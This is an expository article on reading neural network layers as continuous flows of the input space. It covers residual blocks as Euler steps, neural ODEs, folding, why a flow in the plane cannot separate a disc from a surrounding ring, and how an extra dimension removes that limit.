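# Reading neural network layers as continuous flows of the input space

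## Layers, separable classes and flows

A deep neural network is a chain of simple functions, called layers, in which the output of each layer is the input of the next. In a classifier, the first input is a list of numbers that describes an object, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the final output is a score for each class the object might belong to. We can treat each list of numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space, and picture the network as moving these points. The classes start out tangled together, and the layers shift their points until a flat boundary can separate them.

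Since 2017, several groups of mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have interpreted the way layers transform the input space as a flow, the kind of motion a differential equation describes. They do so because the residual block, a very common type of layer, has the same algebraic form as one step of the simplest numerical method for solving differential equations. Other researchers put more weight on the fact that a layer can map separate parts of the space to the same place, which a flow cannot do.

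### Layers as maps from points to points

A textbook layer multiplies its input z by a matrix A, adds a vector b, and applies the same one-variable function σ to each coordinate, giving σ(Az + b). Training adjusts the entries of A and b, which are called the layer's weights. Two common choices for σ are tanh, an S-shaped function that maps the number line into the interval between −1 and 1, and ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes for that input, treated as a point in space.

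*Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers*, a draft textbook chapter by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, shows how a one-dimensional layer moves points by drawing its input and output as two parallel number lines and joining each input to its output. The layer 2x spreads the points out, the layer x + 1/2 shifts them, and ReLU moves all the negative points to 0. In the plane, ReLU moves every point outside the positive quadrant onto one of the axes. The fraction of the space that ReLU moves grows quickly with dimension, because only 1/2^N of an N-dimensional space has all its coordinates positive. With ten coordinates, ReLU sets at least one coordinate to 0 in 1,023/1,024 of the space.

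### What the last layer demands

The last layer of a typical classifier is linear. For each class k it computes a score w_k · z + b_k from the final representation z, and the class with the highest score wins. (Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged.) Take two classes. Their scores tie exactly where

(w₁ − w₂) · z + (b₁ − b₂) = 0,

and this is the equation of a line if z lies in the plane, of a plane if z lies in three-dimensional space, and of a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Class 1 wins on one side of it and class 2 on the other. The last layer can only make flat cuts.

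Two classes are linearly separable if a single flat boundary can put all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other. A linear last layer can classify every point correctly only if the classes are linearly separable in the representation it receives, so the earlier layers must do any bending or rearranging needed. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, call linear separability the goal of representation learning for classification.

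The goal of making classes linearly separable comes from the linear last layer more than from classification in general. Christopher Olah's blog essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) questions whether it is a reasonable goal for a network. In a small experiment, Olah trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until they made about 1% errors on new images. He then removed the last layer and classified each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the final representation, which reduced the error by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Still, nearly every classifier discussed in this literature ends in a linear layer, and "separating the classes" nearly always means making them linearly separable.

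### A disc inside a ring

The same essay gives a data set in the plane that is small enough to reason about by hand. Class A is the disc of points closer than 1/3 to the origin, and class B is the ring of points whose distance from the origin is between 2/3 and 1. An empty band of width 1/3 lies between them.

No line separates the disc from the ring. If a line had the whole ring on one side, the points (5/6, 0) and (−5/6, 0) would both be on that side, since they belong to the ring, and so would the entire segment between them. The midpoint of that segment is the origin, which belongs to the disc, so part of the disc would be on the same side as the ring.

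A change of representation can fix this. Mapping each point to its distance from the origin turns the disc into the numbers from 0 to 1/3 and the ring into the numbers from 2/3 to 1, so a single cut at 1/2 separates them. But the map loses information, because it sends all points on a circle around the origin to the same number, and the original point can't be recovered from that number.

Olah's essay also includes a one-dimensional version of the data, which is useful for calculations. It is the part of the disc and the ring that lies on the horizontal axis. Class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B consists of the intervals from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Because A lies between the two parts of B, a single cut cannot separate the classes.

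### Vector fields, trajectories and flow maps

A vector field is a rule that gives every point in a space a direction and a speed of movement. The surface of a river has one: at each spot the water moves in some direction at some speed. In symbols, a vector field f turns a position x and a time t into a velocity, and a point that drifts with the field obeys the differential equation

dx/dt = f(x, t).

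The path a point takes is its trajectory. The flow map is the function that sends each point of the space to where it ends up after all the points have moved for the same length of time.

For example, suppose the velocity at the point (u, v) is (v, −u). This velocity is perpendicular to the line from the origin to the point, and its magnitude equals the point's distance from the origin. Every trajectory is a circle around the origin, and the flow map for time t rotates the plane clockwise by t radians. The disc and the ring would each rotate in place, so this field would not separate them.

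If a flow's vector field is Lipschitz continuous, exactly one trajectory passes through each point at each time (the Picard–Lindelöf theorem). This is the most important fact about flows for what follows. Lipschitz continuity means that the difference between the velocities at any two points is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, so nearby points have similar velocities. Neural networks with tanh or ReLU activations and fixed, finite weights compute fields that meet this condition.

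Only one trajectory passes through each point at a given time, so two points that start in different places can never be in the same place at the same moment. They can come very close, and they can visit the same spot at different moments. Each point's past is as definite as its future, so running the flow backwards returns every point to where it began.

### Euler steps and residual blocks

Most differential equations have no solution that anyone can write down as a formula, so people approximate the trajectories. Euler's method is the simplest way. Look up the velocity at the current point, move in a straight line at that velocity for a short time h, then look up the velocity again. One Euler step takes x to

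x + h f(x).

The true trajectory curves during that time but the step is straight, so each step introduces an error of order h². *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025), a chapter for students, explains that the accumulated error over a fixed stretch of time is of order h. In the rotating field, a true trajectory keeps its distance from the origin, whereas each Euler step multiplies the square of that distance by 1 + h². After one unit of time, a point is about 0.5% too far out with a hundred steps of size 0.01, about 5% with ten steps of size 0.1, and 41% with a single step of size 1.

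Now for the layer. A residual block adds a computed change to its input where an ordinary layer replaces the input altogether. It takes x to

x + f(x).

In the simplest case, the added change is itself a small layer, so the block computes x + σ(Ax + b). Kaiming He and colleagues introduced networks of such blocks, called ResNets, for image recognition in 2015. They wanted to train very deep networks, and leaving the input in place made that easier. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that the designers did not have differential equations in mind.

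The two formulas differ only by the symbol h, and the whole subject is based on this resemblance. A point passing through a stack of residual blocks resembles a point following a vector field in a series of straight steps, with network depth corresponding to time. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) considered adding more layers while making each step smaller, and took the differential equation as the limit.

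The residual formula of a standard ResNet has no h, so its step size is 1, which leaves a gap in the comparison with Euler's method. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017), one of the early papers to make the connection, adds h to the formula by hand and then reads the result as an Euler step for sufficiently small h. The Euler approximation improves as the number of layers grows over a fixed total time, as *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) notes, but this holds only if each layer's change shrinks in proportion. Adding layers to a real network does not by itself make the changes smaller.

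A second gap between residual networks and flows comes from the weights. Euler's method with a fixed field f(x) uses the same f at every step, so Simone Scardapane's textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes it as a restricted residual network whose blocks all share their weights. In an ordinary ResNet, each block has its own weights. One can let the field change with time, f(x, t), and treat the tenth block as the field at the tenth time step. This is legitimate, but treating the blocks as snapshots of one smoothly changing field adds the assumption that neighbouring blocks have similar weights, which the architecture doesn't enforce.

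The comparison also applies only where a network's dimension stays the same, because a vector field moves points within one space. Image classifiers usually change dimension several times, so Ehrhardt and colleagues put ordinary linear layers between the flow-like stretches to raise or lower it where necessary.

### Stretching and folding

How much the step size matters depends on the question. An error of a few per cent in where a particular point ends up may be tolerable, but a large step can separate classes in a way that differs topologically from a continuous flow.

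A homeomorphism is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. Like stretching a rubber sheet, it can distort a picture badly, but it doesn't tear the picture or merge any two points, and it can be undone. The flow map of a well-behaved field is a homeomorphism, so a flow that stays in the plane cannot get the disc out of the ring. Olah's essay proves that a tanh layer with as many outputs as inputs is also a homeomorphism, provided that its matrix has an inverse. Such a layer, in his words, "stretches and squishes space, but it never cuts, breaks, or folds it". ReLU layers are not homeomorphisms, because ReLU sends all negative numbers to the same value, zero.

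A fold is a map that lays one part of space over another, so that different points land in the same place, as when closing a greeting card brings its left half against its right. The simplest fold of the number line is the absolute value |x|, which turns the negative half over onto the positive half. In the one-dimensional version of the disc and ring, this fold puts both intervals of class B on the interval from 2/3 to 1 and class A between 0 and 1/3, so a cut at 1/2 separates the classes.

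Ren and Lim observe that a single residual block can compute this fold exactly, because

|x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x).

The block has the form x + f(x) with f(x) = 2 ReLU(−x), so by the resemblance above it is an Euler step of size 1 for a well-behaved vector field. But the flow of that field does not fold the line. The field is zero on the positive half, and on the negative half it moves points to the right at a speed of twice their distance from 0, so they slow down as they approach 0 and never reach it. After one unit of time, a point that began at −1 has reached about −0.14, and the order of the classes is still B, A, B.

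The line folds because the step is too large. With step size h, the block multiplies every negative number by 1 − 2h. If h is 1/4, negative numbers halve and stay negative. Four such blocks in a row cover the same total time as the single block of size 1 and multiply negative numbers by 1/16. If h is 1/2, every negative number maps to 0. If h is greater than 1/2, the step overshoots 0 and negative numbers become positive, so the line folds.

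The threshold is an instance of a general rule. If a residual block sends two different points x and y to the same place, then x + f(x) = y + f(y), so the changes f(x) and f(y) differ by exactly the distance between x and y. A block therefore cannot merge points if the changes it adds to any two different points always differ by less than the distance between the points. This condition is a more useful test of step size than whether h equals 1, because any f can be written as h times a field 1/h times as strong. Finding out whether trained networks meet the condition requires measuring them.

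## The view that hidden layers carry data along a flow

The flow view began as a way of drawing a layer, not with measurements of trained networks. Within four years, several groups had turned the drawing into methods for designing networks. Nearly all the early evidence comes from networks designed to behave like flows, and such evidence does not show that ordinary trained networks behave the same way.

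### Olah's moving pictures

A network transforms data in discrete steps, one layer at a time. Olah's 2014 essay, *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, turns each step into a continuous motion. It spreads each of a tanh layer's operations (multiplying by a matrix W, adding a vector b and applying tanh) over a time t that runs from 0 to 1. The multiplication follows a path of invertible matrices from the identity matrix, which moves nothing, to W. The addition becomes x + tb. The tanh operation becomes (1 − t)x + t tanh(x), which equals x at t = 0 and tanh(x) at t = 1.

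An animation can show the layer as a continuous deformation of the plane. In one of Olah's animations, a network with four hidden layers pulls apart two slightly entangled spirals until a line can separate them. In another, a network fails to separate two more tightly wound spirals.

The essay supports the animations with a theorem. If W is invertible and the layer has at least two neurons, the deformation is a homeomorphism at every moment, provided the neurons can be reordered. Reordering is needed because some invertible matrices flip the plane over, and no continuous path of invertible matrices leads from the identity to a flip. Swapping two neurons undoes the flip, and it does no harm because the next layer can take its inputs in any order.

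The theorem shows that an invertible tanh layer is compatible with a flow, but not that the network follows one. The layer determines only the first and last frames of the animation, and Olah chose the frames between. For example, a quarter turn clockwise and a three-quarter turn anticlockwise end in the same place. The choice of frames can also hide the fact that a layer merges points. If ReLU replaces tanh in the formula above, negative numbers shrink smoothly towards 0 and remain distinct for every t below 1, but all become 0 in the last frame.

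Near the end of the essay Olah questions whether ordinary layers are any good at this work, and suggests a different kind of layer. It would learn a vector field and deform the space along it. His example is

F(x) = (v₀f₀(x) + v₁f₁(x)) / (1 + f₀(x) + f₁(x)).

Here v₀ and v₁ are arrows, and f₀ and f₁ are Gaussians, bell-shaped functions that each peak at their own anchor point and fade with distance. Near an anchor, the field points along that anchor's arrow, and far from both anchors it shrinks toward zero. Points from the training set could serve as anchors. Olah gives the formula and a picture of the field, but no experiment with it.

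### Depth as time

Three years later, the mathematician Weinan E (2017) started from the differential equation in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*. E proposed using continuous dynamical systems, which evolve under differential equations, to represent the complicated functions of many variables that machine learning needs. A deep network is then one way to approximate such a system, and numerical analysts know many others. Some of their methods take long steps where little changes and short steps where a trajectory bends, which for a network would mean choosing the layers to suit the problem.

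Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, used the same idea to ask when a deep network is stable, so that a small change in the input does not grow out of control on its way through the layers. They put a step size h into the residual formula and treated the network as a series of Euler steps for

dy/dt = σ(K(t)ᵀy + b(t)),

where the matrix K(t) holds the weights at depth t.

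A small example of theirs sends three points of the plane through ten identical tanh layers with h = 0.1, for each of three weight matrices. The results depend on the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly it stretches or turns space. With both eigenvalues equal to 2, the points (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), which start close together, move rapidly in opposite directions. With both equal to −2, all three points move toward the origin, and the differences between them shrink. With eigenvalues i and −i, the points circle the origin and keep their distances.

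Haber and Ruthotto concluded that the real parts of the eigenvalues should stay near zero, so that the network neither amplifies differences much nor erases them. A classifier can follow this advice only up to a point, because a pure rotation doesn't separate classes. To separate them, the network has to stretch some regions and squeeze others.

Stability also requires K(t) to change slowly with depth. An ordinary ResNet has no such requirement. Haber and Ruthotto therefore added a penalty to the training objective, proportional to

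(1/2h) Σ |Kⱼ − Kⱼ₋₁|²,

which grows when neighbouring layers have different weights. They argued for it with a thought experiment. Removing one layer from a very deep network should make little difference. But if that layer turns the data by 90 degrees while its neighbours do almost nothing, removing it changes everything. The more common penalty on large weights does not prevent this, because it looks at each layer separately.

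Treating depth as time also gave them a training method. They trained a network with few layers, doubled the number of layers over the same total time, filled in the new weights by interpolation, and continued training. On MNIST, the standard ResNet with 8 layers classified 98.41% of the validation images correctly. The 16-layer version matched this before any further training and finished at 98.47%. A flow should behave this way, because halving the step size and doubling the number of steps barely changes each trajectory. The result is some of the best early evidence for the flow view, although it comes from a network with an explicit step size and a penalty that pushed neighbouring layers towards similar weights.

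Their planar experiments are harder to interpret. On 1,200 points that formed two concentric ellipses, every architecture they tried classified all the validation points correctly at some depth. The total time was 20, so the step size was 5 with four layers and about 0.02 with 1,024. A step of size 5 is far too long to assume that it follows the flow. The separated ellipses in their illustration come from a 1,024-layer network with a second set of coordinates that start at zero, so its points could move outside the plane.

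### A differential equation in place of the layers

In 2018 Chen and colleagues replaced the stack of residual blocks with a differential equation. In their model, called a neural ODE, a small neural network with weights θ computes the velocity f(z, t, θ) of a point z at time t. The input is the point's starting position, and the output is its position at a fixed later time, which a standard differential-equation solver computes. The solver adjusts where and how often it evaluates the velocity to meet an error tolerance set by the user. The number of evaluations is the closest equivalent to depth in such a model, and it rose during training.

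Training needs the gradient, which states how the loss (the measure of the model's error) would change with each weight. An ordinary network stores the output of every layer to compute it. Chen and colleagues used the adjoint method, an older technique from control theory. Its central quantity is a(t), the rate at which the loss L would change if someone nudged the point at time t. This quantity obeys a differential equation of its own,

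da/dt = −aᵀ ∂f/∂z,

and its value at the output is easy to calculate. The solver starts there and runs backwards. On the way it recomputes the point's trajectory, which is possible because a flow is reversible, and it adds up the gradient

dL/dθ = ∫ aᵀ (∂f/∂θ) dt

over the whole journey. Memory use therefore stays constant however many steps the solver takes. The paper originally reported that the backward run needed about half as many evaluations as the forward run. In 2026 Vanni and colleagues traced that figure to a logging bug, and the corrected ratio is about 0.8.

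Chen and colleagues tested classification on MNIST. They took a small residual network that shrinks the image twice and then applies six residual blocks, and they replaced the six blocks with a neural ODE. The test error was 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for the original network. So a real flow can replace six residual blocks on this task with similar accuracy, given ordinary layers before it and a linear layer after it. The similar error rates don't show whether the original six blocks were doing anything like a flow.

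The paper's only claim about interpretability comes from a different task, in which Chen and colleagues trained flows to turn a simple random cloud of points into a target shape in the plane, such as two circles. They compared these with normalizing flows, which do the same job with a stack of separate invertible layers. They described the continuous transformations as "smooth and interpretable" and the layered ones as "very unintuitive". They based this judgement on pictures of two-dimensional examples and did not measure how well anyone could interpret the transformations.

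### Invertible in theory, folded in practice

Rousseau and Fablet (2018), in *Residual Networks as Geodesic Flows of Diffeomorphisms*, approached the subject from image registration, the task of warping one medical scan until it lines up with another. A warp should not fold tissue over itself, so registration methods often build it from many small movements along a vector field. The result is a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Rousseau and Fablet argued that the residual blocks of a ResNet move data in the same way, carrying it to a space where a linear layer can separate the classes. *ResNet-LDDMM* (2021), a paper on matching three-dimensional shapes, credits Rousseau's group with first using the idea that ResNets generate diffeomorphisms of the data space.

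The argument assumes that each block's change F(x) is much smaller than x, but even a small change can fold the space if it varies too fast from point to point. For example, near x = 1 on the number line, the change 0.01 sin(1000x) is never more than about a hundredth of x, yet x + 0.01 sin(1000x) folds the line repeatedly. *DFORM* (2024), a method for aligning the vector fields of different models, mentions that a residual network can be made invertible with a penalty during training or a direct limit on how fast each block's change can vary.

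A further problem is that the original ResNet design applies ReLU after adding the change f(x) to the input x, so the full block computes ReLU(x + f(x)). As Rousseau and Fablet note, this makes the block non-invertible, however small f is. Their account fits only the later ResNet designs that leave out this last ReLU.

Their experiment tested the idea on two-dimensional spirals with four networks of 20 residual blocks. In one network, each block had its own weights. In the other three, all blocks shared weights, which corresponds to a vector field that does not change with time. Two of these three also had a penalty for failing to return points to their starting positions when the network ran backwards. One applied the penalty at the training points and the other at random points across the region.

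Rousseau and Fablet checked for folds by plotting the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which a map scales the area of a tiny patch of the plane. A value of 2 means the patch doubles in area. A negative value means the map has turned the patch over. If some patches turn over and others do not, the map cannot be one-to-one.

| Network | Smallest Jacobian determinant | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights in each block | −5.59 | 6.34 |
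| Shared weights | −1.41 | 2.27 |
| Shared weights, penalty at training points | 0.55 | 5.92 |
| Shared weights, penalty across the region | 0.30 | 1.44 |

The ordinary network and the one with shared weights both folded part of the plane. Only the two networks with the penalty stayed positive throughout. All four classified more than 99% of the points correctly, so accuracy can't be used to tell which networks behaved like flows. The experiment supports the flow view as a design, since a network can separate the spirals without folding the plane or losing accuracy. But the flow view fails here as a description of ordinary residual networks, even though the data set is very simple.

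Rousseau and Fablet also expected invertible networks to generalise better and to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Their evidence was that the constrained networks produced smoother boundaries between the classes, but they did not measure either benefit.

### A field made of Gaussians

The most literal version of Olah's suggestion appeared at a conference in April 2018. Vieira, Rangel and colleagues (2018), in *Vector Field Based Neural Networks*, built a classifier whose hidden layer is an explicit vector field,

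K(X) = Σ Vᵢ exp(−|X − μᵢ|²),

where the sum runs over S Gaussians. Each term acts like a gust of wind. It blows in the direction of the arrow Vᵢ, with full strength at the centre μᵢ, 37% of its strength at a distance of 1, and less than 2% at a distance of 2. Every gust has the same reach, because the formula has no parameter for width. Olah's formula divides by 1 plus the sum of the Gaussians, which limits the speed where gusts overlap. This one has no such divisor, so overlapping gusts simply add up.

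A point moves through the field in N Euler steps,

Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ + hK(Xᵢ),

and a logistic function then turns its final position into an estimated probability of belonging to one of the two classes:

ŷ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · X_N + b))).

The estimate equals 1/2 exactly on the line w · X_N + b = 0, so the classifier still divides the transformed data with a straight line. Training adjusts the centres, the arrows and the position of the line.

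Vieira and colleagues tried the method on three two-dimensional data sets: two interlocking half-moons, one circle inside another, and a sine-shaped set of their own. They used two Gaussians, which gave the model eleven adjustable numbers. They trained it from 30 random starts, with learning rates (the size of each training update) of 0.03, 0.3 and 3. On the circles, the training error fell over 10,000 passes through the data. At higher learning rates, it fell less smoothly and varied more between starts. They trained on all the points, with no test set, and the paper reports error curves and pictures but no accuracy figures.

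The experiments also used N = 1 and h = 1, which makes the model one residual block with a Gaussian formula inside. The paper describes the data as particles that follow the streamlines of the field, but in the experiments each point only took a single straight step along the field vector at its starting position.

In the circles example, the network classified most points correctly by pulling the centre of the figure out past the surrounding circle, which a flow confined to the plane could not have done. In the process, points from different parts of the plane landed on top of each other, and the network misclassified points where this happened.

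A single Gaussian on a number line can reproduce the overlap. If its centre is at 0 and V = 2, the velocity at x is 2 exp(−x²), and one full step sends x to x + 2 exp(−x²). The point 0 moves at the peak velocity and lands at 2. The point 1 moves at 37% of that velocity and lands at about 1.74, so the point that started behind is now in front. No flow on a line allows this, because one point could overtake another only by passing through it.

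A continuous map that swaps the order of some points on a line and keeps the order of others must also merge some points. The map here swaps 0 and 1 but barely moves 3, which stays greater than both. It sends 0, 0.59 and 1.96 all to 2, so later layers cannot separate them. If 0 and 1.96 belonged to one class and 0.59 to the other, the network would misclassify at least one of the three.

The field itself preserves the order of the points. If they follow it continuously for one unit of time, 0 moves to about 1.17 and 1 moves to about 1.43. Even two steps of size 1/2 preserve the order, taking 0 to about 1.37 and 1 to about 1.52.

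| Starting point | One step of size 1 | Two steps of size 1/2 | True flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 1.52 | 1.43 |

Shortening V also prevents the overlap. With one Gaussian and one full step, the map folds only if V is longer than about 1.17, and the same threshold holds in the plane. This explains why, on the sine-shaped data, Vieira and colleagues found that a penalty on the lengths of the arrows smoothed the movement and kept different points from overlapping. They recognised that small steps would have a similar effect, and left the case of small h and large N to further work.

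### The thesis, and five real data sets

Daniel Vieira's master's thesis on the same architecture, *Vector Field Neural Networks* (2018), makes the broader claim that every neural network can be interpreted as moving its data through an implicit vector field, one that nobody has written down but that would produce the same movement. Each hidden layer then moves the data a small step along the flow. Like a river, the flow shouldn't suddenly reverse direction, so the field should change little from one layer to the next. Vieira does not test this interpretation on ordinary networks.

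The thesis supplies the test data that the conference paper lacked. It compares the architecture with three standard classifiers on five small data sets, which cover banknotes, radar signals, diabetes and two treatments for warts. Each run used 80% of the examples for training and the rest for testing. The vector-field network came first or second on most measures, though its results often varied more between runs than those of the other methods. Vieira points out that he tuned its settings more carefully than those of the competing methods.

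All these experiments again used one step of size 1. The thesis lists taking many small steps among its most important future extensions, and says this would fully implement the idea of a flow. So its results show that a residual block made of Gaussians can learn ordinary classification tasks, but they provide no evidence about flows.

The models had also grown too large to understand at a glance. For the radar data, the architecture's best case, Vieira used 280 Gaussians in 34 dimensions to learn from about 281 examples. That is almost one Gaussian per example, and about 19,000 adjustable parameters in all. The stated aim of the thesis is to give researchers a physical picture that helps them improve their models, not to make a network's results interpretable.

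### From residual networks to plain ones

The flow view has since spread beyond residual blocks. Chen, He and Tai (2026), in *Neural Flow Operators Can Approximate Any Operator*, treat the continuous flow as the primary object and the number of layers as a choice about how finely to approximate it. Their framework also covers plain layers, which replace their input instead of adding to it. They start from a field with separate linear and nonlinear parts,

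dz/dt = Wz + b + αψ(z),

and divide each time step Δt in two. The first half applies the linear part and multiplies the point by the matrix I + ΔtW, where I is the identity. The second half applies the nonlinear part by solving an equation for the new position. With a suitable ψ, the solution is an ordinary activation function, and the two halves together form a plain layer.

They prove that such flows, with a linear map before and after, can approximate a very broad class of functions as closely as one likes. The result does not establish that training finds such a flow. The step size matters for plain layers too. A plain layer with matrix A can always be written as one step of a flow if the field uses the matrix W = (A − I)/Δt, where Δt is the step size. But unless A is close to the identity, W grows without limit as Δt shrinks, and the step may move the data very far.

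### Claims that measurements could refute

These works contain several claims about what we can learn about a network by viewing it as a flow. The claims are largely independent. For example, a network could take small, smooth steps in a space of several hundred dimensions and still have a vector field that nobody can interpret. Here are the claims in testable form.

1. Trained residual blocks do not merge points. A block certainly meets this claim if the changes it adds to any two points differ by less than the distance between them. Two different inputs with the same output refute it. The claim also has to name a region, because a network may be one-to-one near its training data and fold the space elsewhere.

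2. Neighbouring blocks apply similar vector fields. If so, one should be able to double the number of blocks, halve their steps, interpolate the weights, and get nearly the same outputs. Haber and Ruthotto's network passed a test of this kind on MNIST, but they had trained it with a penalty that favoured similar neighbours. The claim about ordinary networks requires the same result without the penalty.

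3. The classes come apart gradually. A linear classifier trained on each layer's representation in turn should improve a little at every layer. If one or two layers account for most of the improvement, the picture of a steady current is wrong for that network.

4. People can learn how a network separates its classes by looking at its vector field. Someone who studies the field should be able to predict where new points will go and which ones the network will misclassify, and should do so better than someone who sees only the final boundary between the classes. The explanation should also survive retraining. If two runs on the same data reach the same accuracy with quite different fields, an account based on one field describes that run and not the problem.

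5. The parameters of an explicit field have a geometric meaning. In the Gaussian model, the length of an arrow limits how far its gust can push a point. With a single full step, no two points can merge if the lengths of all the arrows add up to less than about 1.17. Anyone with the trained weights can check that sum.

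## What a flow cannot separate, and how extra dimensions help

A flow confined to the plane cannot get the disc out of the ring. This is the main mathematical objection to the flow view, and the usual reply is to add a dimension.

### Why trajectories cannot cross

Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, run the flow backwards to prove that trajectories cannot cross. If two points started in different places and met at some later time, the only trajectory through the meeting point at that time would have to lead back to both starting places, which is impossible.

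On a line, this means that points keep their order, so no flow can swap −1 and 1. When Dupont and colleagues trained a neural ODE to make this swap, it moved both points towards 0, the compromise with the smallest mean squared error.

With f(x) = −2x, the residual block x + f(x) does the swap in one jump, taking x to −x. Dupont and colleagues describe residual networks as solving a differential equation with large errors, and point out that these errors let the networks represent more functions.

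### The ring still surrounds the disc

In the plane, points can move around each other, so an argument from their order no longer works. The proof for the disc and the ring relies instead on the flow map being a homeomorphism of the plane.

1. Take the circle of radius 5/6 around the origin. The whole circle belongs to class B, and the region inside it contains all of class A.
2. The flow carries this region to a new region R, which may have a very contorted shape. R is still bounded. A homeomorphism of the plane sends interior points to interior points and boundary points to boundary points, so the boundary of R is the moved circle, and every point on it belongs to class B.
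3. Let a be any point of class A after the flow. It lies inside R. Draw a straight line through a in any direction. Since R is bounded, the line must leave R on both sides of a, and it does so at boundary points b₁ and b₂. Both belong to class B, and a lies between them.
4. A half-plane that contains b₁ and b₂ contains the whole segment between them, including a. So every half-plane that contains the moved ring also contains the moved disc.

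The proof doesn't use the motion between start and finish, so it rules out every homeomorphism of the plane, not just flow maps. Dupont and colleagues prove the same result in any number of dimensions, for a ball inside a thick spherical shell.

Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026), in *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, reach the same limit by looking at the network's output. Suppose the score for class A minus the score for class B is positive on the disc and negative on the ring. Then this difference has a maximum inside the ring, where its gradient is zero. But if the flow is smooth, small movements of the input can move the representation in every direction. Some of these movements must change the score difference, which is linear in the representation, so its gradient is never zero and the maximum cannot exist.

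The region that the network assigns to class A must therefore extend through the ring to the edge of the data. Kuehn and colleagues call the part that crosses the ring a tunnel, and the network misclassifies any ring points inside it.

But the tunnel can be very narrow. *Deep Learning via Dynamical Systems* (2019) gives general conditions under which flow maps can approximate functions arbitrarily closely, if the error is averaged over the region. Kuehn and colleagues prove that the error at the worst point cannot become arbitrarily small. The two results are compatible because a narrow tunnel has large errors only on a tiny area. A flow of the plane can therefore still achieve high accuracy, even where it cannot achieve perfect separation.

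A flow cannot open a tunnel on a line, so in the one-dimensional version of the data, a flow followed by a single cut can classify at most three-quarters of the total length correctly. One of the two intervals of class B always ends up on the wrong side.

### Olah's width theorem

Olah stated a version of this limit for ordinary layers in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*. No network, however deep, can classify the disc and the ring unless it has a layer with at least three units. The proof covers tanh layers with two units each. If all the weight matrices are invertible, the whole network is a homeomorphism onto its image, so the ring still surrounds the disc.

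The remaining case is a layer with a singular matrix, one whose determinant is 0. Such a matrix flattens the plane onto a line or a point, so it sends every line parallel to some direction to a single point. Olah argues that flattening must mix some points of the two classes, and step 3 above shows why. The line through a in the flattening direction meets class B at b₁ and b₂, so the layer sends a, b₁ and b₂ to the same point, and no later layer can separate them. A layer with only one unit flattens the plane in the same way.

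A plain ReLU network with two units per layer cannot separate the two classes either, although the proof does not cover it directly because ReLU layers can merge points and so are not homeomorphisms. The function ln(1 + e^(kx))/k, a version of softplus, is one-to-one and approaches ReLU as k grows. Suppose a ReLU network separated the two classes, with both trimmed slightly so that they include their edges. Then a softplus network with the same weights and a large enough k would also separate them, which the proof shows is impossible. Residual blocks with ReLU can avoid this limit because they can fold the plane.

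In Olah's example, a network with one hidden layer of two units reached 80% accuracy on the disc and the ring, and a third unit made the problem easy. The one-dimensional version needs two units. If the first switches from 0 to 1 at x = −1/2 and the second at x = 1/2, the left part of class B lands near (0, 0), class A near (1, 0) and the right part of class B near (1, 1). A line can separate (1, 0) from the other two points.

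### Lifting the disc out of the plane

Augmentation does the same for a flow. Give every point (x, y) of the plane a third coordinate z, which starts at 0. Leave x and y where they are, and let z change at the rate

dz/dt = 1/4 − r²,

where r is the point's distance from the origin in the original plane. Since r never changes, each point moves vertically at a constant speed, and after one unit of time its height is z = 1/4 − r².

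Points in the disc have r below 1/3, so they end with z above 1/4 − 1/9 = 5/36. Points in the ring have r above 2/3, so they end with z below 1/4 − 4/9 = −7/36, and the plane z = 0 separates the two classes.

No trajectories cross, and the flow is a homeomorphism of three-dimensional space. The earlier proof no longer applies because a ring in space does not enclose anything. Step 3 used the fact that every line through the point a crosses the moved circle when it leaves R. In three dimensions, R is a curved sheet, and a line can pass through it without touching the moved circle at its edge.

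In this example, the flow and a residual block also give the same result. Each point moves in a straight line at a constant speed, so a single Euler step of size 1 takes it exactly where the flow does.

*Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) uses the same construction to prove a general theorem. Let F be any neural network that takes p numbers and returns m numbers. The construction adds m coordinates that start at 0, keeps the original p coordinates x fixed, and changes the new ones at the rate F(x). After one unit of time, the point (x, 0) has moved to (x, F(x)), and a linear layer can read off the last m coordinates. One extra dimension is therefore enough to match any ordinary network with a single output.

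This answers the objection but gives little support to the idea that the flow explains the separation. The vector field in the proof already contains a complete classifier, F, and the flow only transfers F's output to the empty coordinates. Understanding how the classes became separable would therefore require understanding F.

Zhang and colleagues need more dimensions for a different task, reproducing an arbitrary homeomorphism h and returning the extra coordinates to 0 at the end. They prove that 2p dimensions are enough. For example, no flow on a line can take every x to −x, but half a turn in the plane takes (x, 0) to (−x, 0). In the general construction, each point travels straight from x to h(x) in its original coordinates while it makes a detour through the new ones. The detour is proportional to the point's displacement, h(x) − x. This keeps any two points from colliding, because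 they move in parallel if their displacements are equal and take different detours otherwise.

### Training with and without the extra dimensions

Dupont and colleagues trained neural ODEs on a similar pair of classes, with 1,000 points within 0.5 of the origin and 2,000 between 1 and 1.5 away from it. They ran each experiment 20 times. In one dimension, an ordinary residual network fitted the data easily, but the neural ODE could not. In two dimensions, the neural ODE eventually fitted the training points, though more slowly than the residual network.

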